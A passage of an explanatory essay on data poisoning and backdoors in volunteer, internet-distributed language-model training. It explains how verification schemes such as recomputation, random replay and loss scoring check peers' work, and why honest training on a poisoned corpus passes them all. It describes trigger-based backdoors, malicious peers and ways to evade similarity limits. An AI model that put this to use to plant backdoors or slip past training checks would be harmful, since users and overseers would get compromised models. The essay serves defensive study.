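# Data poisoning in volunteer training runs when every participant is honest

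## Volunteer training runs and two ways to poison them

In a volunteer training run, many computers with different owners train a single machine-learning model over the internet. The group that starts the run, its operator, chooses the model, code and data but owns little or none of the hardware. Each participant, or peer, brings its own. Data poisoning is an attack in which somebody plants examples in the training data so that the model learns behaviour its makers never intended. Recent volunteer runs are exposed to it because they train language models on text from the public web, where anybody can publish. Operators have put much effort into checking that peers do the work they take on, but whether the text is clean is a separate question.

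### From a corpus to an update

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", a good model assigns a high probability to "all" and a low one to "of". In practice the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

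Pretraining is the stage that first gives those parameters useful values. It needs a corpus, the body of text the model learns from. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* describes this corpus as mainly web pages, usually taken from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes snapshots of the web, each with billions of pages.

The training program takes a passage from the corpus, splits it into tokens and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token at each position. Nobody has to label the data because the passage already contains the token that comes next. The program then computes the loss at each position, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a lower probability gives a larger loss. If the correct token is "all", the loss is about 0.82 when the model gave it a probability of 0.44, about 2.5 when the probability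 was 0.08, and zero when the model was certain. The program averages the losses over all positions in a batch of text to get one loss for the batch.

The program next works backwards through the network to find the gradient, a list with one entry for each parameter. An entry records how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. Moving every parameter a small step in the opposite direction therefore lowers the loss. With θ for the parameters, g for the gradient and α for the size of the step (the learning rate), the rule is

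θ′ = θ − α·g

and the program repeats it, batch after batch, until it has used up the corpus or the budget.

The loss in this loop rewards the model for predicting what the text contains, whether or not the text is true, fair or sincere. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of what a model can learn from this: that dahlias and peonies are flowers, that the square root of 4 is 2, and, if the corpus often continues "The professor said that" with "he", that professors are men. Nobody planned to put that last pattern in the text, but data poisoning uses the same mechanism deliberately.

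### Averaging over many machines

Training a large model takes far more arithmetic than one machine can do in a reasonable time. The usual solution is data parallelism, in which every machine holds a copy of the model and gets its own piece, or shard, of the corpus. Each machine computes a gradient on its shard, the machines average their gradients, and all apply the same averaged step, so the copies stay identical.

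Data centres can make this exchange at every step because fast cables connect their machines, but home connections are too slow. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one exchange for a model with billions of parameters would take tens of minutes over a residential link, while a data centre completes an entire step in under a second. Many volunteer runs therefore let each peer take several training steps alone. The peer then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with and sends the difference, called a pseudo-gradient. In the run reported in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each peer took 30 local steps on batches of 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so one pseudo-gradient was computed from about 11.8 million tokens of text. The peer compressed it by a factor of more than 146 before sending it.

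A gradient and a pseudo-gradient play the same part in a run, and the word "update" covers both. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, write the combined step for K peers as

θ′ = θ − α·(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₖΔₖ)

where Δ₁ is the update from peer 1, w₁ is the weight that the run gives it, and so on up to peer K. Equal weights of 1/K make this a plain average, and a weight of zero shuts a peer out. What arrives from each peer is a list of numbers, with the millions of tokens behind it nowhere in view.

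In Agora, a system from the company Pluralis Research, each contributor holds only a few consecutive layers of the model, and contributors with the same layers periodically average their parameters. The training text still enters at the first layer and affects the parameters through the loss.

### Computers the operator does not own

One owner controls every machine in a data centre, but things still go wrong. Avraham and colleagues cite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days during the training of Llama 3 405B, most of them from faults in processors or memory. These faults are accidental, and the owner can inspect a broken processor and replace it.

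In a volunteer run, the operator gives up that control. Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model for 40 days on 330 contributor machines, most of them consumer hardware, and logged 669 arrivals and 607 departures. The operator had no privileged access to those machines. It could publish a program for contributors to run, but it could see only how each machine behaved on the network.

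Volunteer training began on a smaller scale, among people with a shared purpose. In the run described in *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (2021), 40 volunteers, 30 of them Bengali speakers, contributed time on 91 devices to pretrain a Bengali language model. In *Training Transformers Together* (2022), Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues trained an image generator for two and a half months with 37 volunteers.

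Since then, "volunteer" has come to cover several kinds of run. Some operators approve participants in advance, as INTELLECT-1's and Psyche's Consilience's did. Others let anybody with suitable hardware join. Some also pay participants. Gauntlet, which Lidin and Sarfi's group described in 2025, scores each peer's updates and rewards the peer in cryptocurrency. All of these count as volunteer runs because the operator depends on machines that belong to somebody else. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern community-driven and separates it from a large company linking several of its own data centres. The connections between the company's sites may be just as slow, but the company controls all the machines.

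Strangers can do a lot of damage in a volunteer run because their updates are averaged with everyone else's. Suppose ten peers each propose a change to one parameter, and nine of them propose 1. If the tenth proposes 1,001, the average is 101, and the other nine have hardly any influence on the result. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) starts from the problem that a single participant can ruin the run by sending wrong updates, whether on purpose or by mistake. In 2022, Borzunov and colleagues named two remedies, which were to authenticate the participants or to combine updates by a method that resists outliers.

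Payment adds a subtler problem, because a peer that earns money for useful updates can try to earn it without computing anything. It might upload a copy of another peer's update as its own, or register several times and submit the same update under each name. Gauntlet's designers had to plan for both, and they also expected peers to change the recipe in good faith, for example by training on extra data to get a better score. So an operator who wants to know what its peers did needs a way to check.

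### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning needs no access to the training program. Attackers craft examples that carry the behaviour they want, and the model learns it through ordinary training. A poisoned document is one that somebody has placed in a corpus for this purpose. *PoTS* (2025), a paper on detecting such attacks, adds that the resulting misbehaviour may escape human oversight. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists data poisoning among the key terms in its vocabulary of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025).

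Crude poison might make a model worse at everything, which its makers would probably notice. A backdoor is harder to notice. *FedGraph* (2026) defines a backdoored model as one that behaves normally on clean inputs but gives the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or some other feature of the input.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) illustrates the idea with a fairly harmless case, a model that refuses to answer. A cooking assistant with this backdoor would correctly say how long to boil an egg, but if a certain odd word were added to that question or any other, it would refuse to help.

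A model can learn to do this because, if the corpus contains documents in which the odd word precedes a refusal, predicting a refusal after that word lowers the loss on those documents. The gradient therefore pushes the parameters toward that prediction. The other documents don't contain the word, so training on them does little to undo the habit, and the model still learns ordinary cookery from them. A tester who asks a thousand normal questions will get normal answers, and can find the backdoor by asking questions only if one of them contains the trigger.

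### A malicious peer and a poisoned corpus

An attacker can reach a volunteer run from inside or from outside, and the two routes call for different defences.

The inside attacker is a malicious peer that joins the run, accepts a shard and then departs from the agreed procedure. According to *FedGraph*, such an attacker in federated learning (a related kind of training in which participants keep their own data) can pick the trigger, decide what share of its examples to poison, manipulate the training process and choose which updates to upload. Holding only part of the model need not rule out the attack. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) considers a participant that holds a middle section of the layers and tries to plant a backdoor from there during fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining. A malicious peer may also train on poisoned documents of its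 own in place of its shard. In all these cases, a checker can look for a difference between the peer's update and the one that the assigned data and agreed code would have produced.

An outside attacker never joins the run, but puts poisoned text on the web where a crawler may pick it up. Later, a group compiles a corpus from the crawl, an operator adopts the corpus for the run, and a peer receives the shard containing the poisoned document. The peer runs the agreed code on the shard and sends exactly the update it produces. Other peers average in that update, so the poisoned document influences the model even though every participant was honest.

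The peer could not easily have noticed either. In the Covenant-72B run, the operator had already converted the text to tokens, so peers downloaded files of numbers. A person reading at normal speed would also need about three weeks without sleep to finish the text behind a single update.

An outsider who publishes a poisoned document has less control than a malicious peer, who can choose when to act, watch the shared model change and adjust the next update. The outsider cannot tell whether a crawler will collect the page, whether the compilers of the corpus will filter it out, or how much clean text will surround it. But the outsider needs no hardware and no account with the run, and the operator has nobody to ban. One document can also end up in every model trained on the same corpus, including models from data centres. This kind of contamination is therefore a general problem of training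 on web text. Volunteer runs face it in addition to untrustworthy peers, and the defences specific to volunteer runs address the peers.

The formal definitions reflect that emphasis. Gorbunov and colleagues count a participant as malicious when it deviates from their algorithm, for instance by sending arbitrary numbers in place of a gradient. They also assume that every peer can read the whole dataset, so any peer can repeat another's calculation. They take the dataset as given, and training succeeds if it reaches the goal the dataset defines.

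### What a hash can establish

Many of these checks rely on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The same file always yields the same hash, and changing a single byte yields a different one. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits however large the file is, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. Two people can therefore confirm that they hold identical copies of a huge file by comparing their hashes.

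The community project behind CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* publishes SHA-256 hashes for the file of starting parameters that participants download. If a participant's copy matches the published hash, the file arrived unchanged. A match doesn't show that the parameters are good, because these are random numbers and a model that uses them can't produce a sensible sentence.

Hashes serve the same purpose for updates. In the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, peers publish hashes of their gradients before averaging begins, so they can't secretly change the gradients afterwards. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* introduces Psyche, a training network that also identifies each peer's results by a hash. Psyche's designers propose having peers duplicate one another's work and compare the results, while Gauntlet relies on a validator, a participant that scores the updates of others.

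If such checks worked perfectly, a validator could establish that a peer held the right shard, ran the right code on it and sent the resulting numbers. The shard could still contain a poisoned document. When every peer in a run has proved that it did its assigned work, what remains unproved about the data and the model trained on it?

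## How a run checks that a peer did its assigned work

To check a peer's work, a checker must first know what the peer was assigned. All peers in a round have the same model and training recipe, so their assignments differ mainly in data. Volunteer runs therefore start by assigning each peer part of the corpus. A checker can then repeat some of the training or measure how the peer's update affects the model.

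### Assigning the data

If peers picked their own text, a lazy one could train on a single short passage in every round. Gauntlet instead assigns each peer's data, computing it from values that the validator also has. Lidin and colleagues write this as SelectData(seed, p, t), where the seed is a shared random number, p identifies the peer and t is the round number. The same three inputs always give the same piece of the corpus, so the peer and the validator can work out the assignment separately.

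A hash is one simple way to build such a function. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 shards. The program joins the seed, the peer's identifier and the round number, hashes the result, reads the hash as a whole number and divides it by 10,000. The remainder is the shard number. Peer 12 might get shard 4,183 in round 300 and shard 77 in round 301, while peer 13 gets two others. Changing any input changes the hash completely, so a peer cannot steer the result toward a shard it prefers.

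A peer could still rejoin under a new identity to try to get a convenient shard, so the timing of the random seed that decides who trains on what is important. In Psyche, a program on the Solana blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly) coordinates the run. According to Nous Research, this program issues the seed only after enough peers have joined and had time to load the model. A peer that registers repeatedly under new names therefore can't know which name will be assigned a convenient shard.

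Assigning shards also makes copying detectable. Suppose peer 13 uploads peer 12's update as its own. The two peers had different shards in that round, so the update does not fit peer 13's data, and a checker who knows the assignment can test for this. But the peer and the checker must read the shard in exactly the same way, which is partly why Lidin and colleagues distributed pre-tokenized files for Covenant-72B.

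All of this depends on a list of shards that the operator draws up before the run. The seed assigns the shards to peers at random, regardless of the text in each shard.

### Repeating the work exactly

A peer that knows its assignment can still ignore it. Pluralis, the company behind Agora, warns that a worker may send random gradients because they take less computation to produce than correct ones. The most direct way to catch this is to recompute the work. Training is a fixed calculation, so a second machine that starts from the same parameters and runs the same code on the same data should get the same numbers. The checker could then compare hashes of the two results.

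Two honest machines doing the same work often get slightly different numbers, because computers round and the result can depend on the order of the arithmetic. A machine that keeps four digits of every number can add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4 and get either 1,000 or 1,001. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000, and adding the second 0.4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in training, split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of GPU split them differently. A change in the last digit of one sum is enough to change the hash, and the small differences grow over many training steps.

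In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh measured how much the results of two honest machines can differ. They trained the same image classifier on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software version, the same random seed and every available setting for reproducible results. The three models were almost equally accurate, at 89.9% to 90.7%, but their predictions for the same image could be very different. Repeated runs on the same type of GPU gave identical results.

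One way to make different machines' results match is to compute in higher precision than the model needs and round after every intermediate calculation. This removes most of the differences, but it fails when two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If both machines round to whole numbers, one that computes 2.4999 gets 2 and one that computes 2.5001 gets 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor who repeats the work rounds the same way. Near a whole number, this would create a mismatch. If the trainer computes 3.0001 and rounds down to 3, an auditor who computes 2.9999 and also rounds down gets 2. So the trainer logs a direction only for values near the halfway point, and the auditor rounds normally everywhere else.

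With this log, the auditor reproduced the trainer's model exactly for every pairing of the three GPU types. Srivastava and colleagues tested it on full training of the 23-million-parameter image classifier and on fine-tuning of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The logs for GPT-2 were about 20 megabytes per training step, though the auditor used only about 20 corrections per step.

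To compare long runs efficiently, the trainer and the auditor each hash the model's parameters at regular intervals and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree. Each hash above the bottom level is computed from two hashes on the level below, so the single hash at the top, the root, depends on every saved state of the model, or checkpoint. If the two roots match, the runs match. If the roots differ, the parties work down the tree, following the earliest branch that differs at each level. With 1,024 checkpoints, they find the first one that differs in ten steps. The auditor can then show a judge where in the run the trainer departed from the agreed procedure.

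Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, prevent the rounding differences. They work with Gensyn, a company that wants to run machine learning on a network of untrusted machines. Their software library, RepOps, makes every GPU add numbers in the same order. Each entry in the product of two matrices, for example, is a sum of many products. RepOps lets a GPU calculate different entries at the same time but adds the products within each entry in a fixed order. This avoids storing or sending a log, but the GPU can do less work in parallel. Training a Llama model with one billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on a T4, which has less memory.

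Verde gives the same job to two or more machines and brings in a referee only if their results differ. The referee may be far too weak to train the model. Suppose two machines save a hash every 500 steps and disagree after 10,000 steps. Their hashes match up to step 3,500 but not at step 4,000. Both repeat those 500 steps and save a hash every 25, which narrows the disagreement to one group of 25. They then repeat that group, saving a hash after every step, and find the first step where their results differ. By then each has repeated 525 steps, just over 5% of the job.

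A training step is a long series of matrix multiplications and similar calculations. The machines hash the inputs and outputs of each one, which lets the referee find the first calculation on which they disagree. The referee then repeats that one calculation to see which machine is right. If at least one machine is honest, the referee accepts its result. If all of them are dishonest, the referee accepts a wrong result, and if they all agree on the same wrong numbers, no dispute starts.

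Both schemes are hard to use in a large volunteer run. RepOps guarantees identical results only when each participant uses a single GPU, and Srivastava and colleagues also leave distributed training to future work. Each peer in the Covenant-72B run needed at least eight high-end GPUs.

Compression also makes a peer's upload harder to check. Before compressing a new pseudo-gradient, a Covenant-72B peer adds back 95% of a leftover, the parts that compression dropped in earlier rounds. A checker that repeats the peer's 30 local steps does not have this leftover, so it cannot reproduce the upload. The peer could send the leftover, but the checker would then need a reason to trust what the peer sent.

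### Checking a random part of the work

A machine can use cryptography to produce a short mathematical proof that it ran a given program correctly, so a checker doesn't have to repeat the work. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. Repeating all the work takes far less, but still at least doubles the total computation. A checker can avoid most of that extra computation by repeating only a random sample of the work.

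Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes a version in which one machine does the whole job and commits to its checkpoints by publishing hashes it cannot later change. A second machine then repeats only one randomly chosen interval between two checkpoints. If there are 100 intervals and the first machine cheated in one of them, it has a 1% chance of getting caught, so the fine must be at least 99 times what the cheating saves. Such a fine can deter somebody who cheats to save money, but a saboteur who wants to plant a backdoor may be willing to pay it.

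Gensyn says a pass means only that the output was "faithfully produced by the declared model and data". The model itself can still be wrong. The company already uses Verde to check a model's judgements in Judge, its system for verifiable evaluations. Pretraining over the internet is a different and much larger task.

The system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) checks a peer's work by replaying a random sample of its training steps. For each step, it records fingerprints of the data batch, the parameters before and after the step, and the optimizer's state (the running information carried from one step to the next). Each record must start where the previous one ended, and the records form a signed chain, so nobody can add a step or alter an old one unnoticed. If the system replays 1% of the steps, a single false step will probably escape, but a peer that falsifies 500 steps has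 a 99.3% chance of being caught.

The system fingerprints the parameters quickly by multiplying them by a small set of fixed random directions and hashing the result. To change the parameters without changing this fingerprint, an attacker has to alter many of them at once, which the replays are more likely to expose. On a model with two billion parameters, training with the whole procedure took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

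Liu and Sharma designed the system for researchers who want to prove how they trained their own models. A verifier can use it to check whether a particular passage was used in training, but only if somebody already knows which passage to check. The system also depends on a small program that runs on the trainer's machine and signs the records, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge what this program does. The operator of a volunteer run would have to make that assumption about every stranger's computer.

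In proof-of-learning, an older idea, trainers log checkpoints so that a verifier can repeat parts of the run and compare the parameters. However, Srivastava and colleagues cite later work showing that attackers can forge these logs.

### Accepting small differences

Psyche's designers instead accept that rounding will give honest peers slightly different results, and they test honest machines to measure how much those results normally differ. When two peers do the same work, their results should differ by no more than that.

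Psyche's compression makes the comparison unusual. In its strongest form, an update consists of a list of positions, chosen because the largest values sit there, and a plus or minus sign for each. Two honest peers with the same data may choose slightly different positions, partly because their copies of the model have drifted a little apart. Nous Research proposes to measure the similarity in three ways:

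- The Jaccard index measures how far two sets overlap, by dividing the number of shared elements by the number of different elements in both sets together. If one peer sends positions 3, 8, 15 and 40 and the other sends 3, 8, 15 and 41, they share three of five, so the index is 0.6. It ignores the values at those positions and the order in which they appear, so an attacker could shuffle the values without changing it.
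- The Manhattan distance adds up the differences between two lists of values, ignoring their signs. If four values each differ by 0.1, the distance is 0.4. An attacker who matches three of the values perfectly and changes the fourth by 0.4 gets the same distance, so the total can hide a concentrated change.
- The Hamming distance counts the places where two lists differ. The sign sequences + − + + − and + − − + − differ in one place, so the distance is 1. A large change in a value counts no more than a small one, and Nous Research warns that on its own the measure may miss similar sets whose elements have moved only a little.

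An attacker would have to satisfy all three at once, which is harder than satisfying any one of them. Setting the limits takes judgement. If they are too strict, honest peers fail, and if they are too loose, an attacker can push the model a little in every round. Nous Research says that how much influence an attacker could gain this way still needs study.

Nous Research called practical verification an open problem when it introduced Psyche, and its page still described it that way in July 2026. LambdaClass, a development partner, writes in *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* that selected nodes "should recompute" the work of others and that the similarity measures are still being explored. After training a 40-billion-parameter model, Nous Research announced its plans in *The Next Phase of Psyche*. They included more models, more kinds of training and experiments with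 data mixtures, but no finished verification method.

Psyche has a working design for checking that updates are delivered. Some peers act as witnesses and record the updates that arrive in a Bloom filter, a compact row of bits that all start at zero. Each update sets a few bits to one, at positions determined by hashes of the update. If a witness later finds a zero at any of an update's positions, that update never arrived. If all of them are ones, it almost certainly did, though other updates may by chance have set the same bits. The procedure doesn't check whether an update is correct.

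Newer work has made approximate recomputation more precise. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider an owner who pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model. Before the job starts, their method runs the same training honestly on different GPUs and records how much the gradients differ. It then sorts the differences by size and sets a limit at each of several percentiles, instead of adding them into one total as the Manhattan distance does. If a provider tampers with 100 gradient entries out of a million, the total may barely move, but the largest differences will stand out at the top of the sorted list.

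The provider publishes its commitments before a random draw decides which intervals a committee will repeat. In tests by Su and colleagues, the committee caught every case of dropped batches, outdated updates, low-precision shortcuts and data tampering. They also tested an attacker who knew the limits and stayed within them, and this attacker failed to change the model's behaviour as intended in any setting. The check works only if most committee members are honest.

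Honest providers sometimes exceed the limits too. This happened less than 0.5% of the time when the training setup was unchanged, and at most 1.1% of the time when Su and colleagues reused the limits for other datasets, GPUs or settings. Even low rates matter because a provider gets paid only if every sampled interval passes. If 5 of an honest provider's 1,000 intervals would fail and the committee opens ten, the provider has about a 4.9% chance of failing the audit. A run with many peers and frequent audits would need much lower rates, or a rule that allows an occasional failure.

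The owner publishes the dataset as part of the task before the job starts. A provider counts as honest if it trains faithfully on that dataset, and tampering means departing from it.

These methods suit runs in which every peer trains a complete model. In a system such as Agora, which divides the layers among peers, a peer in the middle receives activations (the intermediate results of earlier layers) rather than text, and passes on activations of its own. *SENTINEL* (2026) treats this as a separate problem and checks the activations and gradients passed between layers, because a false value at one stage affects the stages that depend on it.

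### Scoring an update by what it does to the loss

Gauntlet's validator applies a peer's update to the model and measures whether the model improves, without ever repeating the peer's training. This takes much less computation, because the validator only has to run the model on a little text before and after applying the update. Peers can also process extra data, which a check that required identical numbers would penalize.

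The central quantity is the LossScore, which for an update Δ and a sample of text D is

LossScore(Δ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − β·Δ, D)

Here L(θ, D) is the average loss on the text in D with the current parameters θ. The parameters after a trial step along the peer's update are θ − β·Δ, where β sets the length of the step. The trial step is somewhat shorter than a real training step to keep the measurement steady. The validator first uses a random sample of the training data as D. If the loss on the sample falls from 2.500 to 2.497 after the trial step, the LossScore is 0.003 and the update has helped. A useless update scores around zero, and a harmful one scores below zero.

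A peer could get a good score by copying another peer's good update, so the validator calculates the LossScore again on text from the peer's own assigned data. Training on a passage usually lowers the loss on that passage more than on other text. If the loss on the assigned text falls from 2.520 to 2.514, for example, the score is 0.006, which is higher than the 0.003 on the random sample, as expected from a peer that did its work. A copied update was trained on another peer's data, so either score may be higher by chance.

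Because one round can mislead, the validator keeps a running average for each peer, which Lidin and colleagues call μ:

μ ← γ·μ + (1 − γ)·sign(LossScore on assigned data − LossScore on random data)

The sign is +1 when the assigned data gave the higher score and −1 when the random data did, so a round with an unusually large difference counts no more than any other. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly past results lose weight in the average. With γ = 0.9, a peer that starts at zero has μ = 0.1 after one positive result and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19 after a second. If the third result is negative, μ falls to 0.9 × 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.071. A peer whose assigned data scores higher in nine rounds out of ten will settle around 0.8, while a copier, whose assigned data scores higher about half the time, will hover around zero.

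The validator decides who contributed most from the order of the peers within each round, which is more reliable than their raw LossScores. The raw scores vary too much from round to round, even for a peer that does the same thing every time. The validator treats each round as a match among a few randomly chosen peers, ranks them by their scores on random data and updates each peer's rating with OpenSkill, a method for rating players in games with many participants. In the run that Lidin and colleagues report, which trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds, the validators could compare five peers per round.

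A peer's overall score is μ multiplied by its rating. A copier with a μ near zero therefore scores almost nothing, however good the copied update was. The same is true of someone who registers ten times and uploads one update under all ten names, because each name is assigned different data. To turn the scores into payments, the system subtracts the lowest score from each and squares the results. If three peers score 2, 4 and 6, the differences are 0, 2 and 4, and their squares are 0, 4 and 16, so the peers get 0%, 20% and 80% of the reward. This scheme gives an owner of ten GPUs more for running one strong peer than for registering ten weak ones. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the 15 peers with the highest scores each got a weight of 1/15 in the combined update, and all others got zero.

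Tests that need less computation cover more peers in each round. The validator checks that each update arrived on time and in the right format, and that the peer's copy of the model is up to date. To allow this last check, every peer sends two values from each block of its parameters, which the validator compares with its own. Each combined update moves every parameter up or down by exactly the learning rate, so the validator divides the average difference by the learning rate to estimate how many steps the peer has fallen behind. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and an average difference of 0.0002, the estimate is two steps, which is within the limit of three. Each failed test multiplies the peer's μ by 0.75, so four failures in a row reduce it to less than a third of its earlier value.

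In simulations by Lidin and colleagues, a peer that processed 800,000 tokens per round clearly outscored one that processed the standard 400,000, and a peer that had fallen three steps behind quickly dropped in score relative to the others. In the live run, the loss at first fell faster than in a conventional run with the standard amount of data. The researchers take this as a sign that peers processed extra data or tuned their settings, but could not measure how much data each peer used.

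The same freedom limits what can be learned from the score. The sign test shows that an update fits the assigned data better than other data, but not what else the peer trained on, so a malicious peer could do its assigned work and mix in some of its own documents. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a peer may do harm in ways the scoring misses, and that one bad update can get through before the peer's score falls. To limit the damage, they scale the updates so that none can dominate the average by its size. In Covenant-72B, they scaled them relative to the median size.

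Peers also have to trust the validators. Validators stake cryptocurrency, which they can lose for dishonest or faulty work, but in the 1.2-billion-parameter run the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of the 15 peers whose updates counted.

### What a pass establishes

In each row of the table, the corpus stands in the last column, because the operator chose it before any of the checks began.

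| Check | What goes in | What a pass proves | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded assignment | A shared seed, the peer's identity, the round number and the list of shards | Which shard the peer should use; nothing yet about whether it did | The corpus; a seed that peers cannot predict or influence |
| Delivery and format tests | The uploaded update, its time of arrival and, in Gauntlet, a few parameter values | The update arrived in usable form, and in Gauntlet the peer's model was nearly up to date | The corpus; the content of the update |
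| Exact recomputation | The starting parameters, code and assigned data, with a rounding log or a fixed order of calculation | The numbers are exactly those that the agreed code produces from the assigned data | The corpus; at least one honest party to repeat the work |
| Random replay of logged steps | Fingerprints of the data and parameters at each step, and replays of some steps | The run very probably contains no large number of false or undeclared steps | The corpus; a signing program that the trainer cannot forge |
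| Approximate recomputation | The peer's result, a repeated result and the normal range of honest differences | The result is as close to the expected one as honest hardware would bring it | The corpus; a correctly measured range and honest checkers |
| Loss scoring | The update, the current model and small samples of assigned and random text | The update lowers the loss and, over many rounds, fits the assigned data better than other data | The corpus, which supplies both samples; an honest validator |

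## Why an honest update on poisoned data passes the checks

A checker judges a peer's update against the corpus that the operator chose, so any poisoned documents in that corpus affect the update and the standard it has to meet in the same way. Simple algebra makes this exact and shows why averaging over many honest peers does not remove the poison.

### What poison does to the gradient

Suppose a share ε of the tokens in the corpus is poison. The average loss over the whole corpus is then a mixture of the loss on clean text and the loss on poisoned text:

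L(θ) = (1 − ε)·L_clean(θ) + ε·L_poison(θ)

The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so

g(θ) = (1 − ε)·g_clean(θ) + ε·g_poison(θ)

No peer computes g itself, because each one sees only its own batches. But if the operator has shuffled the corpus, every batch is a random sample of it. Each honest peer's gradient then varies with its batch, but its expected value, the average over all the batches the peer might have drawn, is g. Averaging the updates of many peers reduces the random variation without changing the expected value. A run with a thousand honest peers therefore gets a more precise estimate of the poisoned gradient than a run with ten.

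Suppose one token in a thousand is poison, and a parameter has a clean gradient of 0.2 and a poison gradient of −50. The mixed gradient is 0.999 × 0.2 − 0.001 × 50 = 0.1498, so the parameter still moves in the direction clean text would move it, but about a quarter less. Another parameter has the same poison gradient but hardly matters for clean text, so its clean gradient is zero. Its mixed gradient is −0.05, all of it from the poison. A trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary text gives the model many opportunities to learn from the poison with little opposition from clean text, although a real network spreads any behaviour over many parameters.

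The formula holds for the gradient at a single step, but a peer processes its update further before uploading it. A Covenant-72B peer takes 30 steps with AdamW, which adjusts the size of each parameter's step to its recent gradients, and then keeps only 64 values out of every 4,096. Such processing can shrink or enlarge the poison's contribution. In the 1.2-billion-parameter Gauntlet run, the combined update kept only the sign of each entry. A parameter with an entry of 0.1498 would have moved exactly as far as it would have without poison, whereas one with an entry of −0.05 would have taken a full-sized step in the direction that the poison set.

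### Recomputation and loss scoring

All this processing is part of the agreed procedure, and a checker repeats it too. Write F(θ, D) for the update that the agreed code produces from the starting parameters θ and the data D. An honest peer sends F(θ, D), and a checker with the same bytes computes F(θ, D) as well. With exact recomputation, the difference is

F(θ, D) − F(θ, D) = 0

whatever D contains. With approximate recomputation, some rounding noise remains, and the limits allow for it.

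In the schemes of Arun et al. and Su et al., whoever orders the training supplies the dataset, so a participant who trains on it faithfully is honest by definition, even if the data is poisoned.

Both groups name poisoning or backdoors among the dangers they want to prevent, but they mean poisoning by whoever does the training. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of an education start-up that pays a trainer to fine-tune a model on a dataset the start-up has curated. The trainer might add documents that spread misinformation, and an auditor could prove it by repeating the job. If the documents were already in the start-up's dataset, the auditor would train on them too and get the same hash as the trainer.

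An honest peer also passes loss scoring. Almost all the text in its shard is ordinary, so its update lowers the loss on ordinary text. If the validator's sample happens to include a poisoned document, a peer that has learned the document scores better on it.

### How thinly the poison spreads

Poison could be a small part of any one update, judging by the settings that Lidin and colleagues published for Covenant-72B. Each peer processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, in 30 batches, and the whole run used about 1.1 trillion tokens. That is about 93,000 peer-rounds, where a peer-round is one peer's work in one round. An average of 16.9 peers contributed to each round, so the run had about 5,500 rounds. Both estimates assume that every peer processed the standard amount.

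Suppose that 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each are scattered at random through the corpus. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. Even if every document lands in a different peer-round, only 0.27% of peer-rounds contain any poison. A poisoned document would come up about once every 22 rounds, or every eight hours at the run's pace of about 21 minutes per round.

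A poisoned document would fill 0.25% of one batch, and the peer trains on 29 other batches before it uploads its update, so the document makes up less than 0.01% of the tokens in that peer-round. Once the run has averaged the update with those of the other peers, the document's share of the round's tokens is about 0.0005%. A validator that repeated a random 1% of all peer-rounds would repeat two or three of the poisoned ones on average, and would pass them all.

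This calculation illustrates dilution, but it does not show that 250 documents would backdoor a model with 72 billion parameters. The largest models that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters, and 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens. In the Covenant-72B example, 250 documents make up about 0.00002%, partly because the documents are shorter.

### Why robust averaging does not help

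Some runs protect themselves against bad updates by changing how they combine them. One option is the median, the middle value of the peers' proposals for each parameter. Another is the trimmed mean, which drops the f largest and f smallest of n values and averages the rest:

(x₍f+1₎ + … + x₍n−f₎) / (n − 2f)

where x₍₁₎ is the smallest value and x₍n₎ the largest. In the earlier example of nine peers that propose 1 and a tenth that proposes 1,001, the median and the trimmed mean with f = 1 are both 1. A norm limit instead scales down any update whose norm, its overall size, is too large.

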